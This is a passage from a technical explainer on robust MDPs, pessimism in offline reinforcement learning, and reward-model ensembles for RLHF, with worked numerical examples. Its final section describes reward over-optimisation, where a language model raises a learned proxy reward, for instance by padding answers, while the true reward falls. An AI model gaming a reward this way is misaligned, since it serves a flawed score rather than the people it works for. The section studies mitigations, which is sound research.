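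| Inventory | 184 | 233 | 295 | 419 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3.5 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 26.4 |

Weighting raised the guarantee in every row, and on RiverSwim the guarantee from the weighted credible set was more than nine times that from the plain one. Several different Hoeffding-type sets gave the same figure there, 490.18, which suggests that the robust agent took the small reward instead of swimming upstream. If so, the wrong shape led to a worse policy as well as a looser guarantee.

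The best shape also depends on the problem. An L∞ set limits the error on each next state separately, but not the total. Russel and colleagues found that it can do better than an L1 set when one next state is disastrous and the rest are equally good, as in the breakdown example. With 20 states and 1,000 samples for each pair, their L∞ bound lets the adversary move about 7 per cent of the probability into the breakdown state, against 10 per cent for the L1 set. But the L∞ set may be worse when values differ across many states, because the adversary can shift a little probability in all of them. The L∞ set guaranteed less than the L1 credible set on all four problems.

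### Why rectangularity lets worst cases pile up

All of these sets are rectangular, meaning that the adversary may choose the worst model separately for each state or each state-action pair. Rectangularity therefore assumes that the errors in one state do not constrain the errors in another, which is often false.

Suppose a boat has to cross a strait and return, and an unknown current helps it in one direction and hinders it in the other. Without a current, each crossing succeeds with probability 0.9, and the current can raise or lower that by up to 0.1. If it lowers the outward probability to 0.8, it raises the return probability to 1, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.8. A rectangular adversary chooses the worst case for each crossing separately, so it lowers both probabilities to 0.8, and the round trip succeeds with probability 0.64. No current could do this, since it would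 have to oppose the boat in both directions. A robust agent may therefore refuse the trip because of a model its designer knows is impossible.

Rectangularity can lead to over-conservatism even when the errors are independent. Each of the 80 pairs in the earlier example has its own estimate, and a few may be badly wrong, but it is extremely unlikely that all 80 are at the most harmful edge of their permitted ranges. The rectangular set includes that case, and the worst-case value depends on it.

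The shape of the set also affects whether learning helps. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if a rectangular set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models, then some policy that uses only the current state does as well in the worst case as any policy that learns from experience. L1 balls are convex. In the coin-toss example, learning raised the guarantee from 2.4 to 4.3. If the set also contained all mixtures of the two models, one of them would have both actions lead to the good state half the time. Experience is useless under that model, so no policy could guarantee more than 2.4.

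### Why designers keep it

Designers keep rectangularity because it makes the problem solvable. Without any assumption about the set, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst probabilities for each state separately. Its answer is correct only if a single model in the set is the worst for all states at once. A rectangular set always contains such a model, because the adversary can choose each state's probabilities independently. The boat example has no such model, because the current that is worst for the outward trip is best for the return. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a compact convex set must be rectangular if the equation is to work whatever the rewards are.

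Some rectangular sets, such as s-rectangular ones, are less severe than others. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately in each state but faces a joint limit across that state's actions. It can't make every action as bad as possible at once, so the agent may do better by randomising among them.

### Limits on how many states deviate

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) addresses a similar problem outside MDPs, in linear programs with uncertain coefficients. An earlier method allowed all the coefficients to take their worst values together. Bertsimas and Sim introduced a budget for how many may do so. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, and a budget that covers every coefficient gives the full worst case. The "price" is the loss in the objective as the budget rises.

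Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) introduced budgeted uncertainty to MDPs under the name "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) describes the model as one in which the adversary may change the probabilities for at most k state-action pairs, while all others keep their nominal values. In the 20-step breakdown example, if the agent passes through 20 different states and k is 3, the worst-case probability of avoiding a breakdown is about 72 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under the rectangular set. However, the budget limits only the number of pairs changed, regardless of how often the agent visits them. If the agent takes the same action in the same state at every step, one change brings the figure back to 11 per cent.

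In an MDP the budget also makes the calculation harder, because the harm from changing one state depends on how likely the agent is to reach it, which can depend on the adversary's other changes. Evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain and the agent may randomise, or if both the policy and the adversary's choices can respond to the history.

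Randomising may be unacceptable in medicine, where doctors would have to explain why chance determined a patient's treatment. Wu and colleagues therefore studied policies that always take the same action in the same state. They found that computing the best such policy is NP-hard even with two stages and a single reward that can deviate. In the general version, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case reward unless P = NP. A designer who wants both a budget and a predictable policy may have to accept an approximation with no guarantee of how close it is to the best one.

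Another approach limits the total error across the whole table of transition probabilities, measured by an Lp norm. If p is finite, a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The set is then not rectangular and the ordinary robust Bellman equation no longer applies, though Grand-Clément and colleagues note that researchers can design special algorithms for sets bounded by a norm. At p = ∞, the norm limits each entry separately, so the set is rectangular.

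### Shared factors

Errors in different states often have a common cause. For example, a patient's genes affect how a disease progresses at every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model this by building the transition probabilities from a small number of factors. Each factor is a probability distribution over next states, and each state-action pair mixes the factors in fixed proportions. When the adversary changes a factor, it affects every pair that uses that factor. If the adversary can choose each factor separately, an efficient algorithm finds the best policy.

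They compared this with an s-rectangular set on two problems. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a deteriorating machine, with 10 states and 12 factors. In the second, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient with five living health states, using 8 factors. No single probability or factor entry could deviate by more than τ. They also limited the total deviation with a budget in the style of Bertsimas and Sim. The budget for each factor was τ times the square root of the number of states, because they reasoned that independent errors partly cancel. The table gives the results for τ = 0.09, scaled so that the nominal policy earns 100 on the nominal model.

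| | Machine, nominal model | Machine, worst case | Patient, nominal model | Patient, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, factor set | 100 | 90.04 | 100 | 35.63 |
| Robust policy, factor set | 100 | 90.04 | 92.92 | 36.56 |
| Nominal policy, rectangular set | 100 | 85.46 | 100 | 31.51 |
| Robust policy, rectangular set | 97.81 | 86.62 | 89.56 | 38.69 |

For the machine, the nominal policy was already the most robust one under the factor set. The rectangular set led to a policy that gave up 2.2 points on the nominal model to gain 1.2 in the worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clement then drew 10,000 random models in which each probability could vary independently by up to τ. The factor-based policy averaged 97.6 and the rectangular one 95.8. For the patient, the averages were 73.8 and 64.9, respectively.

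These figures favour the factor set, but the patient's worst cases complicate the comparison. The rectangular policy gave up 10.4 points and raised its worst case by 7.2, while the factor-based policy gave up 7.1 points and raised its worst case by only 0.9. The factor-based policy therefore got much less protection per point given up. The two sets also differ in both size and shape, and neither contains the other, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of linking the states.

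Grand-Clément and colleagues later showed that the linking had no effect on the worst case. If rewards don't depend on the next state, as in both experiments, every policy that looks only at the current state has the same worst-case return over a factor set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is because the worst version of a factor is the same in every state, namely the one with the lowest average next-state value, so the adversary gains nothing from choosing differently in different states. The adversary does gain from this in the boat example, because the worse direction for the current differs between the two crossings.

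The advantage in the experiments must therefore come from the set's size and local shape, both of which a designer could reproduce with a suitable rectangular set. Shared causes can still help by making the set smaller. If the designer in the breakdown example knew that all 80 pairs had the same breakdown rate, the 80,000 samples without a breakdown would all count towards one estimate. The rate would then be below 0.004 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the probability of 20 steps without a breakdown would be over 99.9 per cent.

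### Choosing a radius in practice

Changing the confidence level has very little effect with Hoeffding sets. In the 20-state example, lowering it from 95 to 50 per cent shrinks the radius only from 0.206 to 0.195. Russel and colleagues tested both levels on four problems. With the plain Hoeffding set, the lower level raised the guarantee from 490 to 498 on RiverSwim and from 184 to 195 in the inventory problem. Weighting raised both guarantees by more while keeping the confidence at 95 per cent. A more refined inequality may not help either. Petrik and Russell suggested Bernstein's, which accounts for the variability of the data, but in the later experiments plain Bernstein sets never guaranteed more than plain Hoeffding sets.

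A designer can check a radius by simulation, as Petrik and Russell did, by picking a plausible true model, generating many datasets from it, and counting how often the guaranteed return exceeds the policy's actual return. If the permitted failure rate is 5 per cent and 100 datasets produce no failures, the set is almost certainly larger than it needs to be for that model, since a 5 per cent rate would produce no failures only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The designer can then reduce the radius and repeat the test. This calibrates the set only for the kinds of model simulated. Percentile objectives change the decision rule instead of the set, by asking for a return that the policy reaches under most models.

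It also helps to calculate how much nominal return the policy loses at each radius and how much worst-case return it gains. In the patient example, the factor-based policy's returns did not change in either case at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.07 it lost 7.1 points on the nominal model and gained 0.6 in the worst case. At τ = 0.09 the loss was still 7.1 points, and the gain was 0.9. The nominal return fell in one jump between 0.05 and 0.07, where a different policy became the best. Apart from such jumps, changing the radius changes the guaranteed return but not the agent's behaviour.

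A designer who knows the radius at which the policy jumps can calculate how much more data would trigger the change. In the two-action example at the start of this section, the agent prefers b as long as a's radius is above 0.184. The radius is currently 0.2 and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so about 18 per cent more observations of a would reverse the choice if the observed frequencies stayed the same. Someone else has to collect those observations because the agent is in the learning trap.

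## How much pessimism does learning from fixed data need?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, usually produced by another policy, without further contact with the environment (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The records might be hospital files or logs of human driving, two settings where trying out a bad policy could hurt someone. Most offline methods are pessimistic, which means they lower an action's estimated value by a penalty that is larger when there is less data on that action. If the penalty is too small, the agent picks actions whose value it has overestimated, and if it is too large, the agent does little more than copy the policy that produced the data.

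### Why the best-looking action disappoints

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is likely to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose a dataset covers 101 slot machines that pay either 0 or 1. One machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, and the data contain 10,000 plays of it. The other 100 pay out half the time, and the data contain four plays of each. Each of those 100 has a one in 16 chance of paying out on all four plays. About six of them will have a perfect record, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8 per cent. The agent picks a machine with a perfect record, expects 1 per play and gets 0.5 on average.

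Each estimate is right on average, and the error comes from selecting the largest one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a "spurious correlation" because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate both depend on the same data. An action with few observations is especially likely to mislead the agent, since its average can be furthest from the truth.

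An offline agent can't discover the mistake by playing the machine a few more times, as an online agent would, and in a task with several steps the error spreads. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace how this happens. Q-learning values an action partly by the action the agent would take in the next state. If the data contain no example of that next action, the neural network has to estimate its value without data, and no reward corrects the estimate. If the estimate is too high by 8 and γ is 0.9, the value of an action three steps earlier ends up about 5.8 too high.

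Testing the finished policy on held-out records is also difficult. The simplest method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded trajectories to resemble those the new policy would produce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that the amount of data this needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random for 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million follows a given fixed plan throughout. Methods that estimate the value of each state and action can avoid this problem, but only if the data cover what the new policy would do.

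Overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on the loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate:

loss ≤ min over x of [shortfall of x + underestimate of x] + max over x of [overestimate of x]

Here x ranges over all the options, and the shortfall is how much worse x is than the best one. The first part is small if at least one good option has a reasonably accurate estimate. The second part is small only if no option is greatly overestimated. Buckman and colleagues think real tasks usually fail the second condition, because most policies are bad and the data contain little about most of them. An agent that trusts its estimates will then overrate several policies and probably pick a bad one.

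### The lower-confidence-bound penalty

A pessimistic agent ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a multiple of its uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

lower bound = average reward − c × √[log(2/δ) / (2n)]

where n is the number of observations and c sets the amount of pessimism. At c = 1, the true mean is within the penalty of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. The penalty plays the same part as the radius of an uncertainty set, but it applies directly to an action's value.

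Suppose arm 1 has an average reward of 0.5 from 10,000 pulls and arm 2 has an average of 0.9 from four. With δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the logarithm is log(20) and the penalties are 0.012 for arm 1 and 0.612 for arm 2.

| c | Lower bound, arm 1 | Lower bound, arm 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | Arm 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.594 | Arm 2 |
| 0.67 | 0.492 | 0.490 | Arm 1 |
| 1 | 0.488 | 0.288 | Arm 1 |
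| 2 | 0.476 | −0.324 | Arm 1 |

The choice changes when the difference in penalties cancels arm 2's lead of 0.4, which happens at c = 0.4/0.600, or about 0.67.

Either choice can be a mistake. Arm 1's true mean is almost certainly close to 0.5. If arm 2's true mean is 0.9, an agent with c = 1 loses an average of 0.4 per pull by choosing arm 1. If arm 2's true mean is 0.2 and the four pulls were lucky, an agent with c = 0.5 loses an average of 0.3 per pull by choosing arm 2. For an arm with a mean of 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of averaging 0.9 or more over four pulls at no more than 28 per cent, and that bound is too high to rule out luck.

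The better choice on average depends on how common good arms are, and we can't determine that from the four pulls. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior on arm 2's mean and counts the arm's rewards as 3.6 successes in four trials. It would estimate the mean at 0.77 and choose arm 2. An agent that expects most arms to be poor, as if it had already seen eight failures, would estimate 0.33 and choose arm 1. Buckman and colleagues' argument for pessimism relies on a prior like the second agent's.

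At c = 1, the pessimistic agent would switch to arm 2 after nine pulls of that arm with an average of 0.9. That is only five more pulls than it has, but it cannot collect them because the dataset is fixed.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the penalty to tasks with several steps in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). The task lasts H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the algorithm works backwards from the end:

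1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. For each state and action at the current step, use the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ, large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate is wrong by more than its own Γ.
4. If the result is below 0 or above the most that the remaining steps could pay, move it to the nearer limit.
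5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, record that result as the state's value, and go back one step.

Online learners often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration, and PEVI reverses its sign. Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

loss compared with the best policy ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path

A single decision shows where the 2 comes from. Let â be the agent's choice and a any other action. If no estimate is wrong by more than Γ, then

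true value of â ≥ estimate of â − Γ(â) ≥ estimate of a − Γ(a) ≥ true value of a − 2Γ(a)

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest lower bound. The uncertainty about â no longer appears in the bound on the agent's loss, so poorly observed bad actions don't increase it. At c = 1 in the two-armed example, the agent's choice is at most 0.024 worse than arm 1. The corresponding bound for arm 2 is 1.22, which is uninformative because two means between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Both bounds hold with probability at least 80 per cent, because each arm's interval can fail 10 per cent of the time.

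The learner can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, but it may perform much worse than a policy that the data miss.

Theorists measure coverage by dividing the probability that a policy visits a state and takes an action by the probability of that pair in the data (Che, 2025, *A Tutorial*). If a policy visits a pair 20 per cent of the time and the pair makes up 1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 20. Single-policy coverage limits this ratio for one good policy. All-policy coverage limits it for every policy, which is very hard to satisfy in a game like Go, where almost every position can arise under some policy. PEVI needs only single-policy coverage in linear MDPs, where a known list of features determines the rewards and transitions. But Che lists a result that single-policy coverage isn't enough for any algorithm with a reasonable amount of data, even a pessimistic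 one, if the designer assumes only that the learner can represent the value of a single policy.

The guarantee also depends on how tightly the designer can calculate Γ. In a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues use

Γ(s,a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where φ is the list of d features for the state and action, and Λ adds up the features that occur in the data. The penalty is large when φ points in a direction that the data rarely cover. The multiplier β is proportional to dH, apart from a logarithm.

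A table of states and actions is a special case with one feature per pair, so 20 states and 4 actions give d = 80. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyses a tabular version of PEVI with a penalty of order H/√n, and improves the guarantee by a factor equal to the number of pairs. With 80 pairs, the general formula gives a penalty about 80 times larger, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent using the general formula would need about 6,400 times as much data to get the same penalty on the same problem at the same confidence level.

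Even the smaller penalty adds up over a long task. With H = 20 and 10,000 observations of every pair, H/√n is 0.2, and the upper bound on the loss is 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 8 out of a possible 20. The same paper later uses a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, which can be smaller where outcomes vary little.

### Conservative Q-learning and MOReL

Agents that use neural networks face so many states that they may never see the same one twice, so visit counts are of little use. In 2020, researchers proposed several ways to be pessimistic without counts.

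Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the training objective. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, CQL lowers the values of actions outside the data and raises those of actions in the data. For a single decision, a simple version minimises half the squared prediction error, averaged over the data, plus a weight w times a second term. That term is the average value of the actions the learner prefers minus the average value of the actions in the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

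learned value = estimate − w × (learner's probability of the action ÷ the action's share of the data − 1)

In the two-armed example, arm 2 makes up 4 of the 10,004 pulls. If the learner always chooses arm 2, the ratio is 2,501 and the penalty on arm 2 is 2,500w, while the value of arm 1 rises by w. The learner switches to arm 1 once w exceeds about 0.00016.

This penalty depends on an action's share of the data, whereas a lower confidence bound depends on the number of observations. If the dataset were 1,000 times larger with the same proportions, arm 2 would have 4,000 pulls, and its confidence penalty at c = 1 would fall from 0.612 to 0.019. The CQL penalty would stay at 2,500w unless the designer reduced w. A CQL agent can therefore keep avoiding a rare action long after the data have shown it to be good.

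MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, learns a model of the environment and plans inside it. If the agent takes an action that is too unfamiliar, the model sends it to a low-reward absorbing state, which it can never leave. Cohen and Hutter's proof uses a pessimistic model of the same kind. As in the act-or-wait problem, if the absorbing state gives a reward of 0, the agent prefers any familiar action with a positive reward, however high the unfamiliar action's true reward is. MOReL uses a sharp threshold for familiarity, like Cohen and Hutter's β, so a small change in familiarity can switch the agent from avoiding an action to trusting the model's prediction completely.

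MOPO, another method of the time, makes the change gradual by subtracting λ times the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that both MOPO and MOReL fix the amount of pessimism before the agent's task is known.

Some methods penalise the agent for departing from the policy that produced the data. Buckman and colleagues show that in their version, which has a pessimism setting α between 0 and 1, the agent simply imitates the data once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when γ = 0.99. An agent penalised this way may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. If the data mix a few expert trajectories with many random ones, the random actions also make imitation worse, whereas an agent that penalises uncertainty can still learn from the expert.

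### Does theory single out pessimism?

Jin and colleagues prove that PEVI is minimax optimal in linear MDPs, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. Roughly, this means that no algorithm has a much smaller loss on the problem that is worst for it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked whether this is a reason to prefer pessimism. They studied bandits, which are problems with a single decision, and ranked each arm by

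average reward + α/√n

A negative α gives a pessimistic agent, zero gives a greedy agent that picks the arm with the highest average reward, and a positive α gives an optimistic agent that favours arms with little data. All three are provably minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too far from zero.

Comparing worst cases can't separate pessimistic from optimistic agents, because the least-observed arm determines the worst case for both. In the two-armed example, four pulls can't reliably show whether arm 2 is better or worse than arm 1. A pessimistic agent does badly if arm 2 is better, and an optimistic agent does about as badly if it is worse.

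Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't produce an overall winner either. Xiao and colleagues proved that any algorithm that performs optimally in one environment suffers arbitrarily larger regret than the best algorithm in some other environment. They could still describe where each rule does well:

- The pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many observations of at least one good arm.
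- The optimistic rule does well if there is a good arm and the data contain many observations of every arm worse than it.
- The greedy rule needs many observations of both the good arm and all the worse ones.

In simulated bandits with 100 arms, the pessimistic rule performed better when the data came from a policy that mostly played the best arm or a nearly optimal one. The optimistic rule performed better when the data contained only a few plays of the nearly optimal arms and many of the rest.

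Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to prefer pessimism as a default. Suppose m of k arms, chosen at random, have plenty of data and the rest have one observation each. The pessimistic rule then has a smaller regret bound than the optimistic rule with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is only one half with two arms and m = 1, but 99.6 per cent with ten arms and m = 5, because the optimistic rule then has the smaller bound only if the five arms with plenty of data are exactly the five worst.

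Real datasets don't cover actions at random, however. Doctors mostly prescribe treatments they expect to work, so hospital records probably suit the pessimistic rule. Designers most need to improve on failing policies, but the log from a failing policy may cover the bad actions and miss the good ones.

Xiao and colleagues do find a criterion under which pessimism is optimal. It compares an algorithm's regret on each problem with how hard it is to predict the best option's value from the data. Under this criterion, missing arm 2 counts little against an agent, because the arm's value is hard to predict from four observations. Whether that is the right standard depends on the designer's aims. Regret also treats a missed gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.4 as equally bad. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid making its patients worse therefore has a reason for pessimism that regret doesn't capture.

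Buckman and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limitation. For agents that penalise uncertainty, their α multiplies the penalty just as c does in the two-armed example, and the bound on the loss is

min over policies of [shortfall + (1 + α) × the policy's uncertainty] + (1 − α) × the largest uncertainty of any policy

Raising α never increases this bound, because the largest uncertainty is at least as great as that of any single policy. A designer who chooses α to minimize the bound will therefore always choose full pessimism, α = 1. Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1, which can be true of the agent's actual return but not of this bound. For example, if arm 2 really has a mean of 0.9, any α below 0.67 gives a better return than full pessimism.

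### Milder penalties and adaptive policies

Later methods tried to prevent overestimation without lowering values as much. Mildly Conservative Q-learning aims to lower the value of an unfamiliar action to about that of the best familiar one. In the two-armed example, this would put arm 2 at about 0.5, so it would look about as good as arm 1 instead of much better or much worse.

Cal-QL (Nakamoto et al., 2023) prepares an agent for further learning online, where values that are far too low can cause trouble. Suppose training has pushed arm 1 down to 0.1 and arm 2 to −0.3, while their true means are 0.5 and 0.3. When the agent tries arm 2 and receives about 0.3, arm 2 looks better than arm 1, and the agent switches to the worse arm. Cal-QL keeps learned values from falling below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. If that policy earned 0.5, a reward of 0.3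 would not make arm 2 look better than arm 1.

Another objection to heavy pessimism is that an agent can keep learning after deployment. Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2022 for policies that adapt to what they observe then. Suppose the two-armed agent will make 1,000 pulls. A fixed policy chooses one arm for all of them, while an adaptive policy can pull arm 2 five times and then decide. Those five pulls lose at most 2.5 compared with arm 1, and if arm 2's mean is 0.9, staying with it gains 400 in total. The trial would therefore be worth making even under a prior that gave arm 2 only a small chance of being good. In late 2025, Ni and colleagues also argued against relying on conservatism in offline learning over long horizons.

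The example depends on a bad pull losing only one reward, and the case for a trial is weaker if failure is permanent. An adaptive agent also needs feedback after deployment, so a program that recommends a treatment but never receives data on the patient's outcome can't adapt.

### Tuning pessimism in 2026

Zhang and colleagues reduce pessimism as training goes on. Their method uses two neural networks, each of which estimates an action's value, and takes half the difference between the estimates as the uncertainty. (Ensembles of reward models measure doubt in a similar way.) It then searches near the agent's current policy for actions with a high lower bound:

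lower bound = average of the two estimates − β × half their difference

Zhang and colleagues set β = 1 in every test environment, so the formula always equals the lower of the two estimates. For example, estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The limit on how far the search may move from the current policy starts at 1 and shrinks smoothly to 0, because they think the agent needs less pessimism as its policy improves. They report that their approach improved two existing offline methods, TD3BC and Diffusion-QL, on D4RL, a widely used set of offline datasets. However, if both networks make the same mistake, their estimates will agree and the penalty will be too small.

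*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* leaves the choice of how pessimistic to be until the agent is online. Its method, HiP3, first trains a pool of policies that balance predicted reward against uncertainty in different ways. Then, at every online step, a second algorithm picks a policy from a shortlist based on the current state and continues to train that policy.

The experiment behind this design compared policies from such a pool on two online tasks. The most pessimistic policy got the highest return when the online task was the same as in the data, but the most optimistic policy got the highest return when the researchers changed the task's dynamics and rewards. They found the same reversal in four further settings with different tasks and data quality. The best amount of pessimism may therefore depend on how much the world will have changed when the agent starts work, which can't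 be learned from the offline data.

The main tests used three simulated robots from D4RL and 100,000 online steps. A normalised score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table averages the scores over the three robots.

| Source of the offline data | Cal-QL, same task | HiP3, same task | Cal-QL, changed task | HiP3, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 9.9 | 74.7 | 7.4 | 69.3 |
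| Medium-quality policy | 72.0 | 91.1 | 44.2 | 74.6 |
| Training history of a medium-quality policy | 76.1 | 95.7 | 48.3 | 82.3 |
| Medium and expert policies mixed | 104.8 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 82.8 |

The researchers also tested MBPO, an online method that used no offline data. It averaged 71.9 on the unchanged tasks and 59.4 on the changed ones. Cal-QL did far worse than MBPO when its offline data came from a random policy, so its offline training gave it no visible advantage there. With expert data and an unchanged task, Cal-QL beat both MBPO and HiP3. This fits Xiao and colleagues' analysis, in which pessimism helps when the data cover a good action well.

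The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, though, because HiP3 and MBPO learn a model of the environment and Cal-QL doesn't, and the researchers ran Cal-QL with default settings. In a closer test, they kept HiP3's learned model, offline data and training budget but built the pool from five fixed weightings of reward and uncertainty. This lowered the average score on four of the changed-task datasets from 82.1 to 62.6. Both versions had several levels of pessimism to choose from, so the difference must come from how HiP3 builds its pool. Replacing the pool with a single policy lowered the mean score in all 12 changed-task settings.

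HiP3 also didn't settle on one policy. Its most-used policy accounted for 42 per cent of steps on average and never more than 62 per cent. The researchers suggest that a pessimistic policy may work better in familiar states and an optimistic one in states that the data rarely cover. This is plausible, but the selection frequencies alone don't establish it.

### What benchmark scores can't show about safety

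A D4RL score measures average return, so rare disasters can go unnoticed. A policy that always scores 90 has the same average as one that scores 100 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The HiP3 learning curves average five training runs with ten evaluations each. If one evaluation in 100 ended in disaster, 50 evaluations would contain no disaster about 60 per cent of the time. Even if all 50 went well, the disaster rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

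Return may also be a poor measure of harm. When the simulated hopper falls over, the run ends and the agent loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, whereas a real robot that fell might break or injure someone. A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent could have moved too cautiously or kept falling.

The final score also doesn't measure performance during training. HiP3's performance drops at the start of online training before it recovers, and its developers list this as a limitation. The drop hardly matters in a simulation, but in a hospital or on a road, those first steps would affect real people, and they come when the agent has the least experience of the environment.

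Developers can also tune the penalty in a simulator, which they often can't do in the field. HiP3 ranks its pool of policies with trial runs on the target task before online training begins. Ranking them by estimated value instead lowered the average score on four changed-task datasets only from 82.1 to 78.4. That is encouraging, but the agent still had 100,000 online steps to correct a poor ranking.

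For high-stakes uses, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve on the current policy. If coverage is poor, designers should only estimate how well policies would perform, and not deploy a new one until they can collect more data. This protects people from an untested policy, but it can lead back to the learning trap, because the old policy stays in use and may never take the poorly covered action. For example, logging more pulls of arm 1 would still leave arm 2 with only four.

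## Does pessimism about learned rewards cost language models usefulness?

A language model that learns from a fixed set of human judgements can run into the slot-machine problem of offline learning, because the response with the highest estimated value is often an overestimated one. Pessimism can help here too, and how much usefulness the model loses depends on how the developer applies it.

### Over-optimisation

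In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Under the usual assumption,

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then uses the scores to improve the language model's responses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the language model itself, in many small steps.

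The learned reward is only a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. Measuring this with human annotators would require many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained the proxy models on its preferences and treated its scores as the true reward. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

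The distance from the starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. The usual safeguard subtracts a multiple of this distance from the reward. This KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism because it penalises an unfamiliar response whether or not the reward model has scored it correctly.

### An ensemble as an uncertainty set

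A developer can also train several reward models and treat them as an uncertainty set, with each model as one hypothesis about what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores for a response: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five reward models score three responses. All five score a plain answer 0.6. Four score a padded answer 0.3, but the fifth mistakenly scores it 3.2. Four score a good but unusual answer 1.0, and the fifth scores it 0.2.

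| | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| Padded answer | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Unusual answer | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Each rule selects a different response. The mean selects the padded answer because one member scores it too high. Using the lowest score avoids that error but also rejects the best answer, which one member scores too low. The variance penalty selects the best answer in this example for any λ between about 0.03 and 2.3.

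The lowest-score rule is more pessimistic than maximin over the five reward models, because the adversary can choose a different reward model for each response, much as a rectangular adversary can choose a different model in each state. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A language model that gives both responses equally often averages 0.5 under either reward model, so its value is 0.5 under maximin. Its value under the lowest-score rule is 0, because each response's lowest score is 0.

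The members' scores also need a common zero point. Training uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to a member's scores for every response to a prompt would not change how well it fits the data. The lowest score would then come from the member with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) prevented this by adding a training term that pushes the total score of each pair towards zero.

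### The first tests

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons to simulate the frequent disagreement among human annotators.

With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty (λ = 0.5) did not lead to over-optimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. The researchers chose λ = 0.5 because it performed best, but found that most reasonable values worked well.

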